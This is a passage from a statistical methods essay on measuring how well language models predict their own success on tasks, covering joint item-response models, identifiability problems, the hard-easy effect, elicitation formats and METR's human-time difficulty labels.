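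A small sample of models gives only a rough estimate of ρ. Even if we knew every θ and φ exactly, an observed correlation of 0.5 among 20 independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.77.

Real data usually require some changes to the equations. On four-option questions, guessing alone gives a 25% chance of success, so the results equation needs a floor at that level. A stated chance of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the self-prediction equation can't use it directly. One solution is to treat the stated values as ordered categories, using a formula that Bürkner (2019) describes in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*:

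P(category k) = F(t_k − x) − F(t_(k−1) − x), where x = κ_i(φ_i − d_j)

F is the logistic curve, which replaces the noise, and the t values are the boundaries between neighbouring categories. This version suits models that use only a few of the available numbers.

A yes/no self-prediction has two categories and therefore one boundary, t_i, which is how high the log-odds must be before model i tends to say yes:

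P(yes) = F(κ_i(φ_i − d_j) − t_i)

The answers don't let us estimate φ and t separately. With κ = 1, a model with φ = 1 that tends to say yes above a 70% chance behaves the same as a model with φ = 0.15 that tends to say yes above 50%. Setting t = 0 for every model avoids the problem, but φ then reflects both a model's self-assessment and its willingness to say yes.

### A worked example

Suppose three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2 and look as hard as they are, so d = b. Model A has ability 1 and model B has ability 0. Both have φ = 1 and κ = 1, and their self-predictions contain no noise.

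| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of success | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.627 |
| B's chance of success | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| Self-prediction of both models | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.627 |
| B's overconfidence | 0.150 | 0.231 | 0.150 | 0.177 |

Model A's latent gap is zero and its self-predictions are exactly right. Model B makes the same self-predictions as A, but its latent gap is 1 and its mean overconfidence is 0.177. This gap produces 23 percentage points of overconfidence on the middle task and 15 on each of the other two. The assumption that d = b puts θ and φ on the same scale. Without some link of this kind, we couldn't subtract one from the other.

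A latent gap of zero doesn't guarantee accurate self-predictions. If A's sensitivity were 0.5 instead of 1, A would state probabilities of 0.731, 0.622 and 0.378. It would be underconfident by 15 and 11 percentage points on the first two tasks and overconfident by 11 points on the hardest.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and *Reverse engineering of metacognition* points out that random error alone can produce it. Suppose A's sensitivity is 1 again, but its stated log-odds now include noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its average self-prediction falls from 0.881 to about 0.84 on the easiest task and rises from 0.269 to about 0.30 on the hardest. A plot of average confidence against difficulty would make A look less sensitive than it is. The joint model has separate parameters for sensitivity and noise, so it can distinguish low sensitivity from noise.

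### Knowledge about a particular task

The equations so far assume that a model's result and its self-prediction on the same task are conditionally independent. This rules out the most interesting possibility, that the self-prediction contains information about the result beyond what the model's ability and the task's difficulty imply.

For example, suppose model B attempts two programming tasks, both with b = 0. One uses a software library that was common in its training data, and B has an 80% chance of success. The other uses an obscure library, and B has a 20% chance. B states 85% for the first task and 55% for the second. It is overconfident on both, but it gives the higher prediction to the task it is more likely to solve. Under the equations above, the expected self-prediction would be 73% on each task, and the differences from 73% would be noise, unrelated to the results.

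To allow for such knowledge, we can add a term to each equation and let the two terms correlate:

log-odds of success = θ_i − b_j + u_ij

log-odds of c_ij = κ_i(φ_i − d_j) + v_ij

(u_ij, v_ij) ~ bivariate normal with means of zero and correlation r

The term u is how much better the model's chances are on this task than its ability and the task's difficulty imply. The term v replaces the noise and is how much higher the model's self-prediction is than expected. If the residual correlation r is zero, we have conditional independence again. If r is positive, models tend to state higher chances than usual on tasks where their actual chances are higher than usual. Moran and Whiting call this kind of self-knowledge "individuated metacognition" if the model has it without attempting the task.

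This is the same residual correlation that Bolsinova and colleagues describe for accuracy and response time. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* similarly uses a multivariate normal distribution to jointly model people's confidence and the parameters of their decision process.

The size of r affects how much B's expected chance of success changes with its stated confidence. Suppose u and v both have a standard deviation of 1 and r = 0.5. On the task with b = 0, B usually states 73%. If it states 88%, which is one standard deviation higher in log-odds, its expected chance of success rises from 50% to about 61%, whereas with r = 0 it would stay at 50%.

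A positive r can have more than one cause. An AI model's predictions might reflect that it is good at chemistry and poor at law without distinguishing between individual questions in either subject. To test for this, researchers can give each AI model a separate θ and φ for each subject and see whether r falls towards zero. Bolsinova and colleagues recommend this approach of adding a suspected cause to the statistical model and checking whether the dependence disappears. An AI model that solves the task without showing its work before predicting its success would also produce a positive r, so the rules for collecting self-predictions have to prevent that.

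### Fitting the model

The first step is to run each model on each task several times, in separate sessions. A single failure could reflect bad luck or a low chance of success, and only repeated attempts can separate luck from u. If B's chance of success is 50% on every task with b = 0, ten attempts at each will usually give between three and seven successes. If its chance is 80% on half of these tasks and 20% on the others, the counts will cluster around eight and two.

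*Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a Bayesian formula for estimating success rates from repeated attempts and recommends adding attempts until the uncertainty is small enough. With a uniform prior, six successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Sixty successes in a hundred attempts give 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Attempting a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some benchmarks, according to Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Self-predictions are usually much cheaper because the model doesn't have to do the task, so researchers can often afford more of them. The tables can also have gaps, since the software by Fox and colleagues accepts designs in which each test-taker sees only some of the tasks.

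**Priors.** Each parameter then needs a prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. For example, Bürkner gives task parameters a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, which places about 95% of them between −6 and 6. If abilities get the same prior, nearly half of all model-task pairs will have a chance of success below 5% or above 95%, which is unlike most benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues recommend catching such problems with prior predictive checks, which generate artificial data from the priors alone.

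Bürkner prefers to estimate the spread of the task parameters from the data. He recommends giving the standard deviations priors that peak at zero and decrease steadily, and giving correlations such as ρ the LKJ prior, which can treat all possible correlations as equally likely.

**Pooling.** Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, and so do self-predictions collected with the same wording. We can include both facts in the equations:

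θ_i = family average + the model's own deviation

log-odds of c_ijk = κ_i(φ_i − d_j) + w_ik + v_ij

Here w_ik is the shift that prompt wording k causes in model i's self-predictions. The self-predicted abilities can have family averages too.

This structure pulls each estimate towards its group's average, an effect statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the models in a family have an average ability of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new member's estimated ability is 2 based only on its results on ten suitable tasks. The pooled estimate is about 1.3. If the estimate of 2 came from 200 such tasks instead, the pooled estimate would be about 1.9.

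Pooling by family also gives a more realistic estimate of how much information the data contain about ρ. For example, the 20 models that Moran and Whiting tested came from only seven developers.

Pooling can change what an overall success rate means. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions and estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. The average over all questions is about 78%, but their hierarchical model places overall performance midway between the two domains. Which figure is right depends on whether domains or questions should count equally. Researchers face the same choice when they report one latent gap for several benchmarks.

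A computer program then samples thousands of complete sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different values are given the priors and the data. Luettgau and colleagues run four independent chains of samples and check that they agree. If they don't, the data may not be enough to determine some parameters, though Bürkner warns there can be other reasons.

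The draws also give the uncertainty in any combination of parameters. To find the uncertainty in B's latent gap, we subtract θ from φ in every draw and look at the spread of the results. This is safer than comparing separate intervals. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's, but that can also happen because one model has very little data.

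Before trusting the estimates, researchers should simulate data with realistic numbers of models, tasks and attempts, and check that fitting the model recovers the parameter values used in the simulation. Somatori and Kunisato also checked parameter recovery on simulated data. Takayama and Shimizu simulated each of their conditions 100 times, which also let them check whether their standard errors matched the variation between estimates.

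For the joint model, some simulations should set r = 0 to check how often the fit shows self-knowledge that isn't there. Others should break the model's assumptions on purpose, for instance by rounding most self-predictions to 90% or 100%.

**Prediction on held-out data.** The last step is to predict data that the fit did not use. Different kinds of omission test different parts of the model:

- To test r, researchers can hide some results but keep the self-predictions for the same model-task pairs. If a fit with r free predicts the hidden results better than a fit with r = 0, the self-predictions contain information about particular tasks.
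- To test the link between d and b, they can hide every result on some tasks and predict the results from self-predictions alone.
- To test the distribution of θ and φ, they can hide a whole model's results and predict its ability from its self-predictions.

All repeated attempts by one model at one task should be either used for fitting or held out together. If they are split, the fitting data will contain most of the information in the held-out results.

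### One fit or two stages

A simpler option is a two-stage analysis. It estimates θ and b from the results and then compares the self-predictions with them, as Chen and colleagues do with their Rasch-based measure of self-assessment. The second stage needs some way to deal with the uncertainty in b. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, distinguish three approaches:

- The plug-in approach uses a single estimate of each b as if it were the true value.
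- The cut approach takes many plausible values of b from the first stage and repeats the second stage for each, but never lets the self-predictions change the estimates of b.
- The full joint fit uses both tables to estimate everything, so the self-predictions also influence b.

The plug-in approach ignores the uncertainty in b. *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling* (2024) warns that this makes the second-stage results look more certain than they are and can bias them. For example, Takayama and Shimizu held the task parameters fixed when they compared ability estimates from two language model leaderboards, and they note that the resulting errors leave out the uncertainty in those parameters.

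Larin and Kowal (2025) show in *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* that the cut approach can be worse than a good plug-in estimate, even though it seems to solve this problem. They study the effect of air pollution on death rates when pollution is estimated. Estimated difficulty plays the same role in the equation for self-predictions as estimated pollution does in theirs, so their formulas give a rough idea of what to expect.

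Suppose the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1. With 20 models and one attempt each, the standard error of a typical difficulty estimate is about 0.5. The formulas depend on the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between tasks:

λ = 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

If d = b, the true sensitivity is 1 and the true variance of the noise in self-predictions is 0.5, the methods would on average give these results:

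| | Sensitivity κ | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, raw estimates of b | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Plug-in, estimates pooled towards the average | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Cut approach | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Joint fit | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The error in sensitivity carries over to the latent gap. At a difficulty of zero, B's stated log-odds are κφ = 1. If κ is estimated at 0.8, the estimate of φ is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and B's latent gap appears to be 1.25 instead of 1. Adding more models helps, but adding more tasks doesn't, because each new task's difficulty is just as uncertain. In simulations where λ was 0.5, Larin and Kowal found that 95% intervals from the raw plug-in and cut approaches practically never contained the true slope.

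These results favour the joint fit, but only if its equations are correct. Jacob and colleagues warn that in a joint fit, an error in one part of the model can distort all the others. Guggenmos fitted perception before confidence for the same reason. The concern applies here too, because we know much more about what a solved task means than about how a language model arrives at a prediction of "80%".

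The danger is greatest when models share a mistake. Suppose all 20 models overestimate a task's difficulty by one unit, and the joint fit assumes that d = b. The fit weights each source of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error. The results have a precision of about 4, the prior has a precision of 1, and 20 self-predictions with a noise variance of 1 have a combined precision of 20. The estimated difficulty therefore rises by 20/25, or 0.8 units, because the fit counts one shared mistake as 20 independent measurements. If the fit instead allows d to differ from b, with a correlation of 0.6 and equal spread, the same mistake raises the estimate by only about 0.16 units.

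Researchers who have only the first-stage draws of b can approximate a joint fit by giving more weight to draws that explain the self-predictions well. With many tasks, a single draw tends to receive almost all the weight. Larin and Kowal avoid this by weighting the draws for each unit separately and then correcting for the links between units. In their simulations, the results closely matched the exact joint fit.

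Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between the cut approach and the joint fit by comparing how well each one predicts, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For AI systems, the natural test is to predict held-out results. If including the self-predictions makes the estimates of b worse at predicting which tasks models solve, the self-predictions should not influence b.

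## What can the data not settle when nobody has labelled difficulty?

Some parameters of the joint model can't be determined, however much data of the same kind researchers collect, because several values fit the data equally well. Statisticians call these parameters unidentified. Adding models and tasks reduces the error only in the identified ones. Most of the problems below arise because nobody has measured how hard the tasks are, so researchers also have to estimate difficulty from the results and self-predictions.

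### The zero point and the unit

Under the Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves it unchanged. In the example with models A and B, the abilities were 1 and 0 and the difficulties were −1, 0 and 2. If we add 10 to all five numbers, A's log-odds on the hardest task are 11 − 12 = −1, the same as the original 1 − 2 = −1.

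The 2PL also allows a stretch. For any number m and any positive s,

θ′ = (θ − m)/s, b′ = (b − m)/s, a′ = sa

a′(θ′ − b′) = a(θ − b)

With m = 0 and s = 2, A's ability becomes 0.5, the hardest task's difficulty becomes 1 and its discrimination rises from 1 to 2. The log-odds are still 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. Takayama and Shimizu therefore impose two constraints, one to set the zero point and one to set the unit, either on the tasks or on a reference group of models. According to Chen and colleagues' review of item response theory, the usual choice is to give ability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

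Such a constraint is harmless within one analysis, but it makes numbers from separate analyses hard to compare. If average ability is fixed at zero, adding stronger models lowers the estimated ability of every model already in the data, even though their results have not changed.

The self-prediction equation has its own zero point and unit, and choosing them badly can make the results misleading. Suppose a researcher sets both the average ability and the average self-predicted ability to zero. A and B then have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5, and since both had φ = 1, both now have φ = 0. Their latent gaps become −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. The average gap is zero by construction, so a group of models that all overrated themselves would seem to judge themselves correctly on average.

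Sensitivity depends on the unit in the same way. If a model's stated log-odds fall by half a unit for every unit of true difficulty, it could have κ = 0.5 and perceive difficulty correctly, or have κ = 1 and perceive the tasks as half as far apart as they are, with d = b/2. The data do determine the ratio between two models' sensitivities, provided both perceive the tasks alike. They also determine the correlation ρ between θ and φ and the correlation between b and d, because shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change correlations.

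### Overrating oneself or underrating the tasks

Both A and B state log-odds of 1 − b on every task. This could be because both have φ = 1 and perceive difficulty accurately, which is the explanation used so far. It could also be because both have φ = 0 and perceive every task as one unit easier than it is, since 0 − (b − 1) is also 1 − b.

| | Correct view of the tasks | Tasks look one unit too easy |
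|---|---|---|
| Perceived difficulty d | b | b − 1 |
| Self-predicted ability φ, both models | 1 | 0 |
| Stated chances on the three tasks | 0.881, 0.731, 0.269 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.269 |
| Latent gap of A (θ = 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Latent gap of B (θ = 0) | 1 | 0 |

In the left column, A's predictions about itself are accurate and B's are too high, while in the right column B's are accurate and A's are too low. Any mixture of the two, such as φ = 0.5 with d = b − 0.5, fits equally well, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish between them.

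Test designers face this ambiguity when they compare groups of people. A test question shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that a group may do better because it is more able or because the questions are easier for that group. Shifting any amount from one explanation to the other leaves every response probability unchanged. Here the comparison is between two records of the same models rather than two groups of people, so this is only an analogy, but the algebra is the same. The latent gap φ − θ corresponds to the group difference in ability, and b − d corresponds to the DIF effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) add in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, in their version of the problem, this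 shift is the only thing very large samples cannot settle, as long as the test has at least three questions.

The data do settle how far each model's stated log-odds exceed its true log-odds on average, which is 1 for B and 0 for A in both columns. They also settle the difference between the two latent gaps, which is 1 in both columns, but only if A and B perceive the tasks alike. If A has φ = 1 and sees the tasks correctly while B has φ = 0 and finds them one unit too easy, they still state the same chances, but both are now right about their own capability.

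The data can also settle some comparisons between tasks. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) credits Bechger and Maris with showing that the relative difficulties of pairs of questions are identifiable under the Rasch model even when each group has its own difficulties. For self-predictions, this means we can tell whether models misjudge the difference in difficulty between two tasks. Suppose two tasks are equally hard but the models' stated log-odds are 0.7 lower on the one with the longer statement. Either the models think the longer task is harder than it is or they think the shorter one is easier than it is, and as Wallin and Huang caution, we can't tell which from the difference alone.

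Setting d = b for every task removes the ambiguity by ruling out the right-hand column in advance. A joint prior in which b and d both have a mean of zero has the same effect, though it looks like a weaker assumption. It allows individual tasks to look harder or easier than they are, but assumes that these differences average out to zero across tasks. The fitted model will then estimate that B overrates itself by 1, and the output won't show that this estimate depends on the prior.

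It is more honest to put a prior on the average difference between d and b. If that prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the prior on φ is very wide, the 95% interval for B's latent gap runs from about 0 to 2, and adding a thousand more tasks would not narrow it.

Researchers on DIF often assume instead that most questions work the same way in both groups. In Wallin and Huang's example, three of five questions are unaffected and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher wrongly treats the last question as unaffected, that group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is, and the three unaffected questions appear 0.8 harder for the group. Choosing the shift in average ability that minimises the sum of the absolute differences in question difficulty gives the right answer, because the median difference is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues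 show that under the Rasch model this works whenever more than half of the questions are unaffected.

The assumption is reasonable for a school test, where the designers expect a few faulty questions and want to revise or remove them. It is much harder to defend for self-predictions, because models may well judge a whole benchmark to be easier than it is. In the right-hand column of the table, every task is off by exactly one unit, so the median is too. The method would correct for this, give d = b and attribute all of the optimism to φ.

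Studies of people show that the choice of questions can create overconfidence. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed studies in which participants chose between two answers to general knowledge questions and rated their confidence. In 35 samples, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined domain, such as all countries. In 95 others, they had selected the questions some other way or had not described how. Average confidence was 73% in both sets, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so their questions tend to look easier than they are.

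Difficulty explains part of the difference in overconfidence between selected and random questions, but the way the questions were chosen matters too. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues argued in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996) that difficulty explained the difference, since people were overconfident on hard questions even when researchers sampled them at random. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared selected and random sets of hard questions with the same accuracy, 65% on average. Overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones.

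A benchmark that keeps only the questions earlier models got wrong selects tasks in a similar way, and its tasks may look easier to models than they are. The cause of B's error doesn't matter to someone using B on tasks just like those in the benchmark, because B's predictions are too optimistic by one unit either way. It matters when the tasks change. If B overrates its own ability, the error should carry over to other subjects, whereas if these tasks look easier than they are, the error may disappear on ordinary ones.

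### Reporting habits

B's predictions have another possible explanation. B may have φ = 0 and perceive the tasks correctly, so that it acts as if it had a 50% chance on the middle task, but report 73% because it adds one unit of log-odds to every prediction. Exaggerated reporting can also look like sensitivity. Here a model's belief is the chance that guides its choices, not the number it reports. If two models have the same beliefs, one that doubles its log-odds before reporting them has twice the κ of one that reports them unchanged.

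The shape of the error can help separate a reporting habit from a belief, but only if we know in advance what shape each produces. A habit of adding ten percentage points would raise a 2% chance to 12%, while a latent gap large enough to raise 50% to 60% would raise 2% only to about 3%. A habit of adding a constant in log-odds could not be told apart from a latent gap this way. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos) used assumptions about shape and stimuli of known strength to distinguish misread evidence from misreported confidence, but its model largely failed to recover all four kinds of bias at once.

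Brenner and colleagues thought the distinction between belief and habit unimportant in one respect. Experimenters tell participants that the statements they rate at 70% should be right 70% of the time, and some have paid them by that standard. Someone who misses the target has at least failed to use the scale as instructed, whatever they privately believe. In their example, a client whose lawyer gives a 99% chance of winning may be justifiably upset to learn that the lawyer's 99% predictions are right only 75% of the time. The same applies to users of AI models. But a researcher who interprets φ as a model's belief about its own ability needs to know whether excess confidence comes from belief or habit.

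Dai and Wang found that the answer format can strongly affect the confidence a model states. They told models that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty, and then moved the bottom. On a scale from 60 to 100, for example, an answer of 90 corresponds to a confidence of 0.75. The models' answers bunched near the top of this scale, whereas a model that had adapted to it would have used the whole range. The middle 90% of answers from Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, covered only 3.1% of the range. The answers also became less informative. Meta-d′/d′, the accuracy-adjusted measure of resolution, fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. Raising the bottom only to 20 made no significant difference.

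Suppose an AI model answers 90 out of habit on both the standard scale and the scale from 60 to 100. The log-odds are 2.20 on the first scale and 1.10 on the second. With κ = 1, the joint model's estimate of φ would be 1.1 units lower on the second scale, even though neither the AI model nor the tasks had changed.

The models behaved more strangely when given unusual ranges. Asked for a number between 3 and 38, Qwen3-30B gave 21.2% of its answers clearly outside the range. All six models chose multiples of five more than 58% of the time, though these make up only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced meta-d′/d′ slightly for every model. Sampling answers more randomly didn't remove the preference for round numbers.

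In these experiments the models stated their confidence together with an answer, so the effect on predictions made before an attempt could be larger or smaller. The results also don't show which scale comes closest to the models' beliefs, because Dai and Wang ranked formats by resolution, which can be high even if every stated number is too high.

Yes/no answers settle even less than percentages do. The data can't separate the unknown cut-off from φ, or sensitivity from noise. If we double a model's sensitivity, its cut-off and the size of its noise, the probability of a yes stays the same on every task. With percentages, we can see the scatter directly.

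### Noise and the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people are really overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Much of the argument concerns a statistical problem that also affects the joint model.

Error in the estimated difficulties makes models look less sensitive than they are, as in the comparison of two-stage and joint fits. With the figures from that comparison and an average difficulty of 0, a task with an estimated difficulty of 2 has a true difficulty of only 1.6 on average, because the task is hard but the models that tried it were probably also unlucky.

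A model with ability 0 that states its true chance of success on every task would state 17% on a task of true difficulty 1.6. If the task's estimated difficulty is 2, the Rasch formula gives 12%, so the model looks overconfident by 5 points. On a task with an estimated difficulty of −2, it looks underconfident by 5 points. If the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 1, roughly what five models with one attempt each would give, the apparent error grows to 15 points in each direction.

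Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, made a related argument about noise in confidence ratings. Researchers who averaged people's judgements at each level of true probability had found underconfidence, while those who measured accuracy at each level of stated confidence had found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error distorts people's reports of their true judgements.

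Suppose a model's true log-odds of success vary across tasks with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its stated log-odds equal the true ones plus noise with the same standard deviation.

| Tasks included | Average true chance | Average stated chance | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance is 88% | 88% | about 84% | Underconfident |
| Stated chance is 88% | about 71% | 88% | Overconfident |
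| All tasks | 50% | 50% | Neither |

Brenner and colleagues based their reply on the last row. They pointed out that the choice of axes doesn't affect whether average confidence exceeds average accuracy. If one dataset looks overconfident in one plot and underconfident in another, the researcher has chosen a poor measure. In their own experiment, participants predicted how other students had answered a personality questionnaire. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, a difference that sorting can't explain. Harvey (1997) similarly objected that those who called overconfidence a regression artefact seemed to be using "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

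The reply holds for the overall average, except near the ends of the scale, where noise can move the average too. If every task in a benchmark had a true chance of 88%, the noisy model above would state about 84% on average and look underconfident. But the reply doesn't hold for the pattern across hard and easy tasks, which researchers would use to estimate κ.

Random variation in scores can produce that pattern. Juslin and colleagues imagine four participants whose true accuracy and average confidence are both 75%. By chance, two score 80% and two score 70%. The high scorers look underconfident by 5 points and the low scorers overconfident by 5, because overconfidence is calculated by subtracting the score from confidence. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for this dependence on the score and for errors at the ends of the scale, the hard-easy effect almost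 disappeared.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the general condition. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so across a series of tests

cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

The hard-easy effect is present whenever the left side is negative. This happens if

SD(confidence) × corr(accuracy, confidence) < SD(accuracy)

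Someone who rates at random meets the condition, because their confidence and accuracy have zero correlation. So does someone who states the exact chance of success on every question, because luck makes their accuracy vary more than their confidence. Merkle found that if the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect disappears only when the noise in the ratings has a variance of at least 0.167. Estimates from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle concluded that nearly everyone will show the effect, so it can't distinguish between people or between theories of confidence.

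This also applies to language models. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on every task, always predicts 50%, and attempts many sets of 50 tasks. By luck alone, it will score below 43% or above 57% on about a third of the sets, and it will look overconfident on the low-scoring sets and underconfident on the high-scoring ones. A plot of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model adjusts its predictions too little for difficulty. An analysis that allows for error in the results, the difficulties and the self-predictions would give better evidence.

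### One model on its own

With one model and one attempt per task, we can't estimate how hard the individual tasks are. Without a prior, the best fit makes every solved task infinitely easy and every failed task infinitely hard. Using the same prior for every task keeps the estimates finite, but tasks with the same result still get the same estimate. For example, if difficulties have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's ability is 0, every solved task gets an estimated difficulty of about −0.41 and every failed task about 0.41. In their review of item response theory, Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for whole test scores, where one sitting can't separate a person's true score from measurement error without further assumptions.

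It may seem that the self-predictions could fill the gap. If we assume that d = b and that the self-predictions contain no noise, each one reveals the difficulty of its task. Substituting this into the equation for results gives

log-odds of success = (θ − φ) + (1/κ) × stated log-odds

This is an ordinary calibration curve, which a researcher could fit without item response theory. Its intercept is the negative of the latent gap and its slope is 1/κ, so reporting the gap and κ instead adds no information. The estimates are also easy to misread, because any noise in the self-predictions lowers the slope and makes the estimate of κ too high.

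Repeated attempts help because they show the model's chance of success on each task. But a 20% chance on one task and an 80% chance on another could mean that the first task is harder for every model, or that this model is particularly weak at it. Only results from other models can show which explanation is right.

### Designs that separate the explanations

Suitable data, often including the models' answers to an additional question, can resolve most of these ambiguities. On the middle task, B has a 50% chance of success but states 73%. The next table compares what B would do under each explanation. R is a reference model that also has a 50% chance of success on this task.

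| | B overrates itself | The task looks too easy to B | B habitually reports too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's stated chance for itself | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A bet worth taking above 60% | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| B's stated chance for R | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| B's estimate of the time a human expert needs | Correct | Too short | Correct |

Researchers can avoid a spurious hard-easy effect by splitting repeated attempts at each task into two batches, using one to sort the tasks by difficulty and the other to measure the success rate. Tasks that looked hard only because of bad luck then have higher success rates in the second batch, and a model whose predictions match its true chances no longer looks overconfident on them. Asking a model the same self-prediction question repeatedly also shows how much its answers vary. Repetition cannot separate φ from d, however, because B's optimism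 would be the same every time.

Researchers can ask for the same prediction on a 0–20 scale, in words and as a yes/no answer, and give each format its own shift in the equation for self-predictions to account for differences between formats. The yes/no question can include a cut-off, such as "Is your chance of success above 30%?", and be repeated at 50% and 70%. The point at which a model switches from yes to no gives its estimate without the model having to produce a number. A habit common to all formats, such as a general tendency not to report possible failure, would remain in φ.

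**Scored bets.** Bets penalise exaggeration. If a contract pays $2 for success and costs $3 for failure, accepting it is profitable only above a 60% chance of success. By varying the stakes across tasks, researchers can find the chance at which a model stops accepting. Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices roughly matched their stated chances, which is some evidence that those statements are not just a reporting habit. A cleaner test would offer the bets in separate sessions that don't ask for a number, since a model might otherwise just match its bets to the number it gave. Money mentioned in a prompt may also give a language model little incentive. Training the model with a proper scoring rule would give its reports consequences, but would also change the self-predictions the researchers wanted to measure. Whatever the stakes, B would accept the same bets whether it overrated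 its own ability or underrated the tasks' difficulty.

**Predictions about other models** address that last ambiguity. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe a person's expected quiz score as the sum of the quiz's simplicity and the person's own luck or skill. The score that person expects for someone else includes the same simplicity term, so misjudging the quiz affects both predictions, while misjudging their own skill affects only the prediction about themselves. Similarly, if B also states 73% for R, it probably underestimates the tasks' difficulty, and if it states 50% for R, it probably overrates itself.

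The inference assumes that B judges R's ability correctly. Telling B how often R solves tasks of this kind would undermine the inference. If B underestimates how hard the tasks are and is told that R solves only half of them, it can conclude that R is weak and correctly predict 50%, so both explanations again lead to the same prediction.

A model that knew little about R could also be too optimistic about R on hard tasks, even if it perceived their difficulty correctly. Moore and Healy's theory describes a similar effect in people, who know little about their own performance after a quiz and even less about anyone else's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand, especially for others. Someone who expected 5 points out of 10 and scored 2 will tend to guess a score between 2 and 5 for themselves and a higher one for other people. They overestimate their own score and still believe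 they did worse than average. Ignorance about R would also make the model too pessimistic about R on easy tasks, whereas a general tendency to find tasks too easy would raise its predictions on both easy and hard tasks. Researchers should therefore use several reference models and a wide range of difficulties.

Human completion times, or a fixed reference set of tasks, can anchor difficulty b by giving it a zero point and a unit that stay the same across analyses. They don't anchor perceived difficulty d. Even if we knew exactly how long every task took a human expert, B might still underestimate the difficulty of every task by one unit. To anchor d as well, researchers can ask B to estimate the human times and compare its estimates with the real ones. Consistently short estimates would suggest that B underestimates difficulty. This works only if B judges difficulty the same way when it estimates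 human times as when it predicts its own success, which may not hold because tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for AI models.

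## Can difficulty be estimated from AI results instead of set by people?

The joint model needs a difficulty for every task. People can set it in advance, usually by timing how long skilled workers take, or researchers can infer it from which AI models succeed at the task, as the Rasch model does. Estimates from AI results are cheaper than human labels, but they depend on which AI models were tested. Human labels also give difficulty a unit that anyone can understand.

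### Human completion time

The best-known human difficulty labels come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the remaining tasks, it uses expert estimates or times recorded during quality checks.

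METR then fits a curve to each AI model separately:

P(success) = F(β(log h − log t))

F is the logistic curve, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each task's difficulty is fixed in advance at log t, so only h and β are estimated from the results. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes if β = 1 and about 12 minutes if β = 0.6.

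With human labels, a task's difficulty stays the same no matter which AI models attempt it. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the others' horizons, and METR can place a model on the scale using only that model's results.

### The limits of human time

Human completion times are a noisy measure of task length. In a 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore probably too long. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this a rough guide and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere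 from 0% to 60%.

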